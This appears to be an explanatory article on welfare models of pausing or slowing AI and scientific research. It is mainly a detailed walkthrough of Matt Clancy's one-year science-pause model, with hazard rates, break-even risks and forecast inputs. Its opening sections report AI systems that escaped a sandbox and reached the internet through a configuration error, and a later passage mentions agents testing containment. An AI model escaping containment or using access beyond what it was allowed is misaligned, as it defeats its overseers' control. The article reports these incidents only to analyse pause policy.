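# Welfare models of pausing or slowing AI capability research

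## What does it mean to put a value on pausing AI research?

A welfare model of a research pause estimates how much better or worse off people would be if a line of research stopped for a while and then resumed. A pause delays the medicines, income and knowledge that research brings. Research may also create a new danger, which a pause may postpone or leave people better prepared for. Economists and philosophers have built such models for biotechnology and for artificial intelligence (AI). The inputs are mostly forecasts and judgments, because nobody has data on a catastrophe that has not happened, so a result means little without the assumptions behind it.

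The question became practical for AI in 2026. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased system escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. OpenAI stopped training again that month after a research system used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security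 concerns*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next system until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

### One path minus the other

The basic operation is a subtraction. Take the future in which research pauses, add up how well everyone's life goes in it, and take away the same total for the future without the pause:

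$$\Delta W = W_{\text{pause}} - W_{\text{no pause}}$$

If $\Delta W$ is positive, the pause does more good than harm. The future is uncertain, so each $W$ is an expected value, the sum of the values of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Anything the pause doesn't change cancels out, so a modeller need not know how good life will be in 2060, only how much the pause changes it. But if the pause changes whether anyone is alive in 2060, the whole value of that year enters the sum.

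The welfare function is the rule that turns the wellbeing of many people at many dates into the single number $W$. A simple one looks like this:

$$W = \sum_t \frac{N_t \, u(c_t)}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of people alive in year $t$, $c_t is each person's income, $u(c_t)$ is the wellbeing, or utility, they get from it, and $r$ is the discount rate. Better health can enter through $N_t$, because fewer people die, or through an extra term in $u$. The formula counts everyone, including future generations. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whichever path the world takes, so it excludes the generations that extinction would prevent but still includes patients who die waiting for a cure.

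The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later wellbeing loses weight. At 2 percent, wellbeing 35 years away counts half as much as wellbeing today. Some people defend discounting as an ethically permissible preference for the near over the far, but many philosophers reject that view. A separate reason to discount is that the future may never arrive. If each year carries a 1 percent chance that something unrelated to the research kills everyone, a 1 percent discount rate accounts for that risk without favouring the present. Economists who discount money usually add that later people will be richer and need an extra dollar less, but $u$ already accounts for that in the formula above.

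It does so through its curvature, meaning how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. With log utility, $u(c) = \ln c$, every doubling of income is worth the same, whether from \$50,000 to \$100,000 or from \$100,000 to \$200,000. With a more curved form, $u(c) = -1/c$, the second doubling is worth half as much as the first, and any further rise in income, however large, adds no more than the second doubling did. A rich society with utility of this shape has little to gain from faster growth, but its people still have their lives to lose. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which includes a detailed model of a one-year pause in science, finds that in two earlier growth models a society shifts its effort towards safety as it grows richer. The shift is larger the faster the value of extra consumption falls.

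Weighing income against deaths also requires a value for being alive compared with not being alive, which neither formula for $u$ provides. The expression $-1/c$ is negative at every income, so without an added constant the welfare function would count each death as an improvement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-year pause delays benefits and so loses the world 5 percent of one year's welfare. Suppose it also removes a tenth of the risk of an imminent catastrophe that would destroy the next hundred years' welfare. The pause is then worthwhile if a tenth of the risk, times 100 years, exceeds 0.05 years, which happens when the risk is above 0.5 percent. This is the break-even risk, at which pausing and not pausing are equally good. Discounting future welfare at 2 percent a year reduces the lost century to about 43 years' worth of welfare and raises the break-even risk to about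 1.2 percent. Counting ten thousand undiscounted years instead lowers it to 0.005 percent. Modellers like to report break-even figures because readers can compare them with their own estimates of the danger, but the figures depend heavily on ethical choices about how to count future welfare.

### Danger per month and danger per step

A catastrophe with an unknown date needs a way to express risk over time. The usual tool is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how an AI company might pace its work, gives a convenient case. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up over a year to a cumulative hazard $H$ of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within that year is

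$$1 - e^{-H} = 1 - e^{-0.12} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11 percent. It falls slightly short of 12 because the catastrophe can happen only once. To reach the end of the year the world must get through every month in turn, and twelve chances of roughly 99 percent, multiplied together, leave a little under 89 percent.

The difference between cumulative hazard and probability matters mainly when the risk is large. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, and a safety measure that halves this hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent. Halving the probability directly would give 37.5 percent and overstate the measure's effect.

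In many models, the new danger does not exist until a particular date, the onset, when the hazard jumps. Clancy calls the period after the onset the "time of perils", when the yearly risk of death or catastrophe is higher than before. In his report, the onset comes when scientific progress enables small groups to design deadly viruses. The hazard can also rise gradually as the technology improves, as it does in Gan's model.

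The source of the hazard matters as much as its size. State risk accumulates with the time spent at a given level of technology, just as each winter spent living on a flood plain brings another chance of a flood. Step risk comes from each advance to a new level, however long the advance takes. A forager who tries unfamiliar wild mushrooms takes a risk with each new kind, and waiting longer between tastings reduces that risk only if the forager spends the time studying a field guide. Gan applies this distinction to AI. A system already in use creates state risk, because longer use gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system with unknown properties creates step risk.

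Because of this distinction, a pause can make catastrophe more likely. If development takes 18 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and step hazards that total 0.2, the cumulative hazard is 0.38 and the probability of catastrophe is about 32 percent. A twelve-month pause during which nobody improves any safeguard leaves the step hazards unchanged and adds 0.12 of state hazard, which raises the probability over the full 30 months to about 39 percent. Such a pause might still be worthwhile, because a catastrophe that arrives a year later leaves people an additional year of life.

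### What stops, and what carries on

A pause here means a temporary stop to capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. A slowdown lowers the rate of that research without stopping it. Either can delay a given milestone by twelve months, but a pause adds all twelve months at one level of capability, while a slowdown spreads them over every level still to come, including the most dangerous ones. During a slowdown, people also receive some of the new benefits. If state risk rises with capability, an early pause therefore adds less of it than a slowdown that causes the same delay.

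An AI company can also stop one activity and continue with others. Gan divides a laboratory's computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Pausing capability research frees its chips, and using them to serve customers is a different policy from using them for safety research. A company can also pause deployment without pausing capability research, by withholding a finished system from the public while its own staff use it to build the next one.

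The stoppages of 2026 covered different kinds of work. OpenAI's in September covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a system improves through trial and reward, and the company's internal use of its most advanced systems. Anthropic's delay concerns pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a system acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so by the definitions above Anthropic adopted a slowdown. This fits the position its chief executive takes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it. Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a system that advances the frontier before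 using it for research on the capabilities of later systems.

The pass-through of a pause is the share of its length by which it delays the onset of danger. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs both Anthropic measures through the group's model of AI progress. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a pass-through of roughly 5 to 7 percent. The 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the rapid phase of AI development, postponed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the pretraining figure is somewhat too low. Still, the gap between the results for the two measures is large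 enough to show that modellers can infer little from a pause's length unless they also know which activities stop.

### Five channels

A pause can change total welfare through later benefits, later onset, more protection, more information and a changed position against rivals.

The main drawback of a pause is that the benefits of AI arrive later. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years afterwards. In aggregate, a one-year delay may lose one year's worth of improvement, which can look small compared with the centuries that follow. For people who die during that year, the loss is permanent, and a welfare function has to add up both kinds of loss.

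Later onset of the danger works in the opposite direction, because people gain the safer time before it even if it is certain to come. Clancy also considers the possibility that a defence against engineered viruses arrives from elsewhere, perhaps from AI, while the research that makes such viruses possible is still delayed. A pause that stopped only the dangerous research would be better still. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted in 1955 that anyone could manage this, since it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". When the same research produces both the benefit and the danger, delaying one delays the other, a problem known as coupling.

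People use the extra time to build protection. How much they gain depends on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the later hazard. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved very little because the systems of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's systems. In his November essay, he also objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. A fixed probability would mean that safety productivity is zero. His objection is sound, but it doesn't show how large safety productivity is, and Gan points out that nobody has measured it in units of hazard.

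A pause can also be valuable because it produces information that changes later decisions. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and they found software flaws that the company had not known about. Fixing the flaws was a form of protection. The tests also provided information about how easily agents could get out, which could have justified a longer pause if the result was bad enough or an earlier restart if it was reassuring. In a welfare model, such information has zero value if no possible finding would change the plan.

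How a pause affects a developer's position against rivals depends on who else pauses. A company or country that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor, which then creates the same danger at nearly the same time. If all the leading developers pause, their order stays roughly the same. Lifland hopes that an American pause would show China that the United States is serious and so help to bring about an international agreement. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is hard to reconcile with Lifland's figure of two to three days. If six weeks without pretraining barely slow Anthropic's progress towards dangerous capabilities, they should barely affect its place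 in the race. If Anthropic does lose its place, rivals may reach those capabilities at about the same date anyway. Either way, most of the value of such a delay would have to come from the security and alignment work that Anthropic does in the meantime.

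## How does the model of a one-year pause in science work?

Matt Clancy's model leaves out rivals because all scientific research in the world stops for one year and then resumes. The pause therefore affects welfare only by delaying the benefits of science and the danger, an engineered pandemic. Clancy, an economist, ran the innovation programme of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his report, and he wanted to know whether helping science along might do more harm than good. The pause is hypothetical, a way to estimate what a year of science is worth. Clancy told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he borrowed this method from the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, who had asked what people would lose if all research and development stopped for a year.

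### A parent's choice

In the May 2024 version, Clancy begins with a parent who knows that the time of perils will start on the day their child is born. From then on, everyone faces an extra annual probability $d$ of dying in an engineered pandemic. The parent can't prevent this, but stopping science for a year would delay it by a year. Clancy asks whether the parent should do so.

If science continues, the child spends one more year in danger and so has an extra chance $d$ of losing a whole lifetime's wellbeing, $U$. A child who dies will have no children, so the grandchild's $U$ is at stake as well, and the cost comes to $2dU$. The benefits reach only the grandchild, because discoveries take decades to change ordinary lives. Higher income raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a fraction $x$ and longer life raises it by a fraction $y$, which together come to roughly $(x + y)U$. The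 parent is indifferent when cost and benefit are equal:

$$2d^*U = (x+y)U \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{x+y}{2}$$

Clancy calculates $x$ by assuming that a year of science makes everyone 0.25 percent richer in every later year. He measures income by its natural logarithm and values a year of healthy life at 2 units on that scale. A 0.25 percent rise in income adds about 0.0025 units to each year, so $x$ is 0.0025 divided by 2, or 0.125 percent. He bases $y$ on world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been growing by 0.338 years annually. He attributes about 56 percent of that growth, or 0.19 years, to science, which makes $y$ 0.261 percent of a lifetime. The break-even $d^*$ is half the sum of $x$ and $y$, which is half of 0.386 percent, or about 0.2 percent a year. A parent who expects the new danger to kill more than one person in 500 every year should therefore choose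 the pause.

Clancy doubts that $x$ and $y$ are much less than half or much more than twice these values, which puts the break-even somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4 percent. The break-even also depends on how far ahead the parent looks. If great-grandchildren count too, the cost rises to $3dU$ and the benefit to $2(x+y)U$, which raises the break-even to 0.26 percent. With each further generation it gets closer to 0.39 percent, because only the child bears the risk without receiving the benefit. This assumes that the benefits last. If they faded after a generation or two, looking further ahead would strengthen the case for the pause.

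### The two futures

The full model replaces the family with the world's population. Each living person's wellbeing in year $t$ is

$$u_t = 2 + \ln\left(\frac{y_t}{y_0}\right)$$

where $y_t$ is now income in year $t$ and $y_0$ is income today. The 2 supplies the value of being alive that log utility lacks on its own. On this scale, saving one year of healthy life is worth as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year. Doubling someone's income adds 0.69 units, about a third of the value of being alive at today's income.

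Clancy adds up this wellbeing over everyone and every future year. He discounts later years only because the world may change so much that past trends no longer help predict the future, for example through nuclear war or an AI that transforms the economy. He calls the period before such a break the current "epistemic regime" and assumes it has a 2 percent chance of ending each year. Year $t$ therefore has a weight of $0.98^t$. He also assumes that a one-year pause makes no difference to how well things go after the break, so those futures cancel out.

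If research continues, the time of perils begins after 15 years, and from then on a fraction $d$ of the population dies of the new danger each year. If research pauses for a year, the time of perils begins a year later, which means the pass-through is 100 percent. The pause has no other effect until after 74 years, when income per person grows by 0.75 percent instead of 1 percent for one year. Growth then returns to normal, but income stays about a quarter of a percent lower than it would have been. Death rates also fall more slowly during the year of slower growth.

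Clancy subtracts the pause from the path where research continues, so a positive result means that research should go on. (This is the reverse of the order used for $\Delta W$ above.) The difference has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{research}} - V_{\text{pause}} = {} & -d \, n_0 \, \Delta && \text{pure peril} \\
& + N_T \, (G-g) \, \frac{\bar{L}}{1-d} && \text{pure income} \\
& + N_T \, U_{T+1} \left[ L - \frac{\bar{L}}{1-d} \right] && \text{pure health} \\
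& + N_T \, G \left[ L^2 - \frac{\bar{L}^2}{1-d} \right] && \text{health-income interaction}
\end{aligned}
$$

The pure peril term is the harm that comes before any benefit. $n_0$ is today's population, and $\Delta$ is the wellbeing, per person alive today, that Clancy expects between the start of the danger and the arrival of the benefits in year 74. With his parameters, $\Delta$ is about 77 units, or 39 years of healthy life at today's income. Continuing research exposes all this wellbeing to one more year's risk, so the term can only count against research.

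The pure income term can only count in favour of continuing research. $N_T$ is the expected number of people alive in year 74, allowing for the chance that the current era has ended by then. $G$ and $g$ are the growth rates of 1 and 0.75 percent. $L$ is the number of future years of life that each of those people can expect for themselves and their descendants, about 70 if there is no time of perils, and $\bar{L}$ is the same quantity after a pause. People are a quarter of a percent richer in all those years if research never stopped.

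In the pure health term, the bracket is the change in the number of future life-years, and $U_{T+1}$ is the value of a life-year at the incomes people will have by then. The change can be positive or negative, because research reduces deaths from ordinary disease but also adds a year of exposure to the new danger. The last term accounts for continued income growth. A life-year gained in the 23rd century is worth more than one gained in the 22nd, so a change in population matters more the longer it persists.

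A higher $d$ weakens the case for research because it makes the extra year of danger more harmful and leaves fewer survivors to benefit from better medicine and higher incomes.

### Where the numbers come from

The 74-year lag has two parts. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to turn into technology in a rich country, based on how long patents take to cite scientific papers and how long research spending takes to show up in an industry's productivity. He allows another 54 years for the technology to reach the average person in the world. In 1970, for instance, world life expectancy was 56.1 years, which the United States had reached in 1920. Such lags average 48 years for health and about 60 for income, and 54 is the midpoint. He added this second part after the report's first version. The danger can spread much faster, because an engineered virus can cross the world in weeks or months.

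This difference in timing favours the pause. At a discount of 2 percent a year, wellbeing in year 15 has 74 percent of its full weight, and wellbeing in year 74 has only 22 percent. If a discovery takes 20 years on average to become technology, most of this year's research comes too late to cause a danger that begins in year 15. Clancy still assumes that stopping this year's research delays the danger by a full year, and he tests other starting dates separately.

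The loss of income rests on a chain of estimates. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year, and Clancy, following the economist Chad Jones, attributes roughly half of this to technology and the rest to causes such as longer schooling. How much of the technology depends on science? In a 1994 survey, corporate research managers said that about 20 percent of their projects relied on publicly funded research, and in 2018 about 26 percent of American patents cited a scientific paper. Clancy assumes that inventions which draw directly on science make up 30 percent of the value of technological progress and would slow by half during the pause. Inventions which draw on it indirectly make up another 50 percent and would slow by a fifth. Together this takes away a quarter of one year's progress:

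$$0.30 \times 0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.25$$

The two slowdown rates are guesses, as Clancy more or less admits. They apply only to a short pause, during which inventors can keep working through existing science. He thinks a permanent halt would nearly end technological progress.

The 2 percent annual chance that the era ends is the sum of three guesses. The largest is a 1.6 percent annual chance of transformative AI, which implies a 27.5 percent chance by 2043. That is near the middle of the range from an Open Philanthropy panel, whose members put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. Clancy adds 0.08 percent for human extinction from other causes and 0.3 percent for a major break in economic growth. He told 80,000 Hours that this parameter is very important for the results, and that he had chosen to be humble about the future, but someone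 else might ask why he hadn't picked 5 percent.

### From forecasts to a yearly risk of death

The most important input is $d$, which cannot be estimated from records of past events. Clancy takes it from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, and specialists in various dangers, 14 of whom worked on biosecurity. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then with the other group. The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For more distant questions, they rewarded participants who wrote persuasive arguments or correctly predicted what other people would forecast.

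In one question, superforecasters and biosecurity experts estimated the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put it at 0.25 percent by 2030, 1.5 percent by 2050 and 4 percent by 2100. The biosecurity experts gave 1.22, 8 and 10.25 percent for the same years.

To derive $d$ from these answers, Clancy first removes the effect of other upheavals. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the world by 2060 may report a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 for that reason alone, even if they think the danger is high while the world stays as it is. Clancy corrects for this using the tournament's forecasts of extinction and explosive economic growth. For the biosecurity experts, he has to rely partly on forecasts by other specialists, including those in AI. The correction raises the biosecurity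 experts' figure for 2100 from 10.25 to 14.62 percent and hardly changes the superforecasters' figure.

Clancy then converts the forecasts into yearly chances. For superforecasters, 0.25 percent over the seven years to 2030 is about 0.04 percent a year. Their forecast for 2050 is too high for the yearly chance to stay at that level, so he assumes the chance jumps on a single date. A jump in 2038 would have to double it to 0.08 percent, and a later jump would have to be larger. He chooses a fairly late date to avoid understating the danger, but not one so late that it implies a sudden extreme spike. The same method gives 2037 for the experts. Both dates are about 15 years after 2023, and the model's onset is based on them.

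The last step converts the risk of a pandemic into a person's yearly risk of dying in one. After the tournament, the organisers also asked about pandemics that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity, and about ones that would kill everyone. Clancy assumes that pandemics that kill between 1 and 10 percent of people kill 2 percent on average, and that larger ones short of extinction kill 20 percent on average. On the superforecasters' numbers, a person's yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic rises from 0.0020 percent to 0.0041 percent at the onset. The increase, $d$, is 0.0021 percent. On the experts' numbers, the risk rises from 0.0075 percent to 0.0460 percent, so $d$ is 0.0385 percent.

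Excess deaths in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, came to roughly 0.1 percent of the world's population. The superforecasters' $d$ is equivalent to one additional year like that every 48 years, and the experts' $d$ to one every two and a half years. Either value could also represent much worse events that happen less often.

These inputs are poorly supported. Clancy himself says there is only weak evidence that forecasters expect a time of perils, because the changes over time are mostly small compared with the uncertainty in the medians. The sudden jump is his own assumption, which he fits to a handful of numbers. The two groups also failed to agree despite having months to argue, and their values of $d$ differ by a factor of 18.

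Clancy sides with the superforecasters, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to see less danger. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and the bottom fifth put it at 7 percent. However, people who are good at predicting others' forecasts aren't necessarily good at predicting events. Clancy also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01 percent. Worry about AI shouldn't affect estimates of natural disasters, so at least one group is biased. Clancy thinks that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes, while events have corrected superforecasters' errors.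 This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on catastrophes.

His third piece of evidence is a 2014 report in which specialists estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently one took place. This is only weak evidence against their estimates, because if attacks happen independently and average 2.75 per decade, about a quarter of decades would have one attack or none.

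### What a dollar of science buys

Clancy reports his results as the return on a dollar. He divides the total gain in wellbeing by the \$357 billion that he estimates the world spends on science in a year, and compares this with the gain from giving one dollar to a person who earns \$50,000 a year, which is Open Philanthropy's benchmark. With log utility, this gift is worth 1/50,000 of a unit. A return of 100 means that a dollar spent on science does 100 times as much good as the gift. A pause would also free the \$357 billion for other uses, but giving money to people who earn \$50,000 a year has a return of only 1, so leaving this out of the calculation makes almost no difference.

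| Forecast used | Yearly added risk $d$ | Total return | Pure income | Pure health | Interaction | Pure peril |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 331 | 68 | 175 | 88 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 | 173 | 88 | −2 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 65 | 135 | 73 | −33 |
| Break-even | 0.1545% | 0 | 56 | 34 | 37 | −127 |

(Some rows are off by one because of rounding.)

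If the superforecasters are right, the danger barely reduces the value of science. If the experts are right, it reduces that value by 28 percent, but the return is still 239. Pausing is better only if $d$ exceeds about 0.15 percent a year, which is four times the experts' estimate and more than 70 times the superforecasters'. A danger of that size is equivalent to an event that kills half of humanity about once every 320 years.

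Clancy also tried a case in which better scientific institutions both speed up research by the equivalent of a year and improve protection. He assumed the extra year would cut the new danger by 0.26 percent of its size, the same proportion by which he thinks a year of science cuts ordinary deaths. This raises the break-even to about 0.18 percent. At the forecast levels of danger, however, the improved protection adds only 6 percent to the gains under the experts' forecasts and almost nothing under the superforecasters'.

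The annual chance that the era ends matters far more. Raising it from 2 to 5 percent, with everything else unchanged, lowers the break-even in Clancy's formula to about 0.014 percent. That is below the experts' forecast, so on their numbers the pause would be worthwhile. The break-even falls because the benefits take so long to arrive. Wellbeing in year 74 would have only about 2 percent of its full weight, while wellbeing in year 15, when the danger begins, would still have 46 percent. Clancy describes an annual chance of 2 percent as a cautious choice that already favours the pause, and it is, compared with what the tournament's participants seem to believe (between 0.05 and 0.7 percent). Anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a couple of decades would choose a much higher chance, and the break-even would then no longer be above the experts' forecast.

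### Why his preferred return is so much lower

More than half of the baseline return comes from the pure health term, which depends on a simplifying assumption. To solve the model by hand, Clancy assumes that the population grows at a steady 0.6 percent a year, with birth and death rates falling in parallel. After a pause, the death rate stays slightly above its old path forever, so the population grows at 0.5967 percent a year instead. This difference compounds, and after 300 years there are about 1 percent fewer people than there would have been without the pause. People by then are all much richer than anyone today, and the model counts the wellbeing of every missing person as a loss caused by the pause.

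The figure of 0.5967 also appears to contain a slip. If science accounts for 56 percent of the yearly fall in death rates, a pause should remove 56 percent of one year's fall. The growth rate Clancy uses removes only 44 percent, the share not due to science. Correcting it would raise the baseline return from 331 to about 405. His preferred model uses the right share, so the results he relies on most don't change.

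That model starts from American survival tables, which record or forecast how many people born in each decade from 1900 to 2100 live to each age. Clancy fits a curve to them and adjusts it to world life expectancy. On this curve, medical progress slows as life expectancy rises, and nobody lives past 120. A one-year pause sets health back by about seven months. The model fixes births at 130 million a year with or without a pause, and the population eventually levels off at around 13 billion. Because a pause can shorten lives but can't prevent births, the calculation is closer to a person-affecting view.

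Without a time of perils, the return on science is now 69, with 39 from income, 25 from health and 5 from their interaction. The return is 68 with the superforecasters' risk and 48 with the experts'. Clancy chooses roughly 60 as the best single figure in his report, and in the interview he gives about \$70 of benefit per dollar before subtracting the danger. He trusts this version more because it fits population forecasts better and depends less on the far future. It also values better health at about two-thirds as much as higher income, while the baseline values health at two and a half times as much. The economist William Nordhaus had estimated that longer lives were worth about as much as all other gains in consumption, which is closer to this version's ratio than to the baseline's.

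A return of 69 is equivalent to about 246 million years of healthy life from one year of the world's science, or eleven days for each person alive today. On the experts' forecast, the danger reduces that gain by a little over three days per person. Clancy tried to check the scale against his own life. Forty years of progress at 1 percent a year should have made it 20 to 30 percent better, and he found that believable after listing remote work, streamed music, vaccines and many small savings of time. One well-off American's impression is weak evidence, but the example shows how large the benefits of ordinary progress are in the model.

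Although the return falls by four-fifths, the break-even falls only from about 0.15 to about 0.13 percent (0.12 in one passage of Clancy's report), because the benefit of delaying the danger shrinks too. In the baseline, people who survive because the danger came a year later have descendants who add to the population for ever. With births fixed, the delay helps only people who are already alive when the danger would have begun, since everyone born later spends their whole life in the time of perils either way. The parent's simple sum gave a similar figure, 0.2 percent, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three calculations use nearly the same estimates of how a year of science affects income and health.

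A break-even of 0.13 percent is still more than three times the experts' median, and it would mean a death toll worse than that of Covid-19 in 2021 every year for as long as the era lasts. But the model keeps births fixed at 130 million a year even after a pandemic that kills everyone, and such pandemics account for 0.0228 percentage points of the experts' 0.0385 percent. Clancy therefore needs a separate extension to count the future that extinction would take away.

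## What if nobody knows when the danger begins?

Clancy assumes the danger begins 15 years from now, a date he inferred from a few forecasts that could easily be wrong by a decade or more. Whether such an error matters depends on how much a year's postponement is worth and how quickly that value changes as the onset gets closer. The calculation below is an illustration that is much simpler than Clancy's model and doesn't come from any published source.

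### What a later start is worth

Suppose that wellbeing stays at today's level, so that each year of it counts as one unit. The new danger begins in year $t$ and from then on kills a fraction $d$ of people every year. Let $r$ be the combined yearly rate for discounting and for the chance that the present era ends. Expected welfare per person is then

$$W(t)=\int_0^t e^{-rs}\,ds+\frac{e^{-rt}}{r+d}$$

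The integral covers the safe years. The fraction covers everything after the onset, when each further year loses weight at the rate $r+d$, because it counts only if the era lasts and people survive. A later onset adds safe time and pushes the dangerous period further away. The derivative gives the net gain per year of postponement:

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=e^{-rt}\,\frac{d}{r+d}$$

With $r$ at 2 percent, the biosecurity experts' $d$ of 0.0385 percent and an onset in 15 years, one year's postponement is worth about 0.014 years of present welfare, or five days for each person alive. (This treats every death as a lasting loss to a population that otherwise replaces itself, roughly as Clancy's baseline does.)

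The date matters less than the size of the danger. The five days would become seven if the danger began tomorrow, and just under four if it began in 30 years. Using the superforecasters' $d$ instead of the experts' cuts the value to about seven hours.

Uncertainty about the date slightly raises the value of postponement, as long as the average date stays the same. Suppose the danger is equally likely to begin at once or in 30 years, for an average of 15. Postponement is worth seven days in the first case and just under four in the second, which averages to about 5.3 days, compared with 5.1 for a certain onset in year 15. The average is higher because $e^{-rt}$ is convex. It falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so an early onset adds more value than an equally late one takes away. An exponential distribution, in which the onset has the same chance of coming each year if it hasn't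 come yet, gives almost the same result. With a mean of 15 years, it raises the value from 0.0140 to 0.0145 years, or from about 5.1 to 5.3 days.

This effect is so small that it matters whether the mean or the median stays fixed. Forecasters usually report medians. An exponential distribution with a median of 15 years has a mean of almost 22, and the value of postponement then falls to 4.8 days. It may also be uncertain whether the danger will come at all, and a 50 percent chance that it never comes halves the value.

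The same model also covers a danger that grows gradually, at least while the yearly risk is small. Such a danger is roughly equivalent to many small onsets at different dates, and a pause delays each of them. If the danger rises steadily over the next 30 years to the experts' $d$, a year's postponement is worth 5.2 days.

The calculation so far assumes that a pause delays the onset of danger by its full length. If the pass-through, the fraction of the pause that becomes delay, is lower, the value of the pause falls in proportion. It falls further if the date may already be settled. With a pass-through of one half and a 50% chance that the date is already settled, a value of five days falls to 1.25 days. For AI, the pass-through may be even lower, because rivals and computing power keep advancing during a pause.

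Multiplying averages in this way can still overstate the value. A pause in basic science can hardly delay a danger that is a year away, since the discoveries behind it have already happened, but near onsets are the most valuable to delay. Suppose the danger begins either at once or in 30 years, and a pause can delay only the later onset. Multiplying by the average pass-through of one half gives a value of 2.7 days. The correct value is 1.9 days, because delaying the later onset brings a smaller benefit.

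### Just in time, or too late

Clancy tests his assumption about when the danger begins with two extreme cases. In one, the danger would begin next year, but pausing science now would delay it by a full year. This would require discoveries to turn into weapons instantly, and he considers it an implausible worst case. In the other, the danger has already begun and a pause can't delay it. The table gives the return on a dollar of science in his baseline model, in the same units as before.

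| Forecast used | Yearly added risk $d$ | Danger in 15 years | Danger now unless science pauses | Too late to delay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 0% | 331 | 331 | 331 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 325 | 330 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 227 | 305 |
| Break-even for immediate onset | 0.132% | 43 | 0 | 251 |

If the danger begins 14 years earlier, the return falls by only 5 percent under the experts' forecast. The break-even risk falls from 0.1545 to 0.132 percent, which is still more than three times the risk the experts expect. Clancy concludes that his main results don't depend much on the start date, and the simple formula supports this conclusion.

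Whether a pause can delay the danger matters more. Under the experts' forecast, the return is 227 if a pause can still delay a danger that would otherwise begin immediately, and 305 if it can't. The difference of 78 is the value of delaying the danger by one year, equivalent to about 13 days of healthy life for each person alive. The simple formula gives seven days for an immediate onset. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the growing population and rising incomes in Clancy's baseline.

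If a pause comes too late to affect the danger, the return on science is positive at every level of danger short of certain death. The same people die of the new danger with or without the pause, so the pause only lowers income and health. That loss shrinks as the danger grows, because fewer people survive to bear it, but it never becomes a gain.

A pause can come too late even before anyone has used the new weapons. Clancy suggests that published papers may already contain the knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic, and that AI could make it usable. If basic science no longer limits progress in AI, as he thought was arguably true in 2024, pausing basic science wouldn't delay this. He puts the chance that the danger needs no further discoveries in fundamental biology at about 50 percent, assuming the experts are right about its size. He also thinks the most pessimistic experts' forecasts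 fit this case better than a danger that begins years from now. Someone who expects a terrible danger very soon seems to have the best reason to pause, but may be describing a world in which it is already too late for a pause to help. A pause helps only if it stops work that is still needed to create the danger.

### Waiting for a remedy

In the simple formula, delaying the danger by a year is never worth more than a year of present welfare, however deadly the danger is, because people get one more safe year and then face the same threat. Delay can be worth more if a remedy is coming from somewhere else, because people who survive until it arrives are permanently safe. Clancy's example is an AI revolution, largely independent of academic science, that eliminates the threat of engineered viruses.

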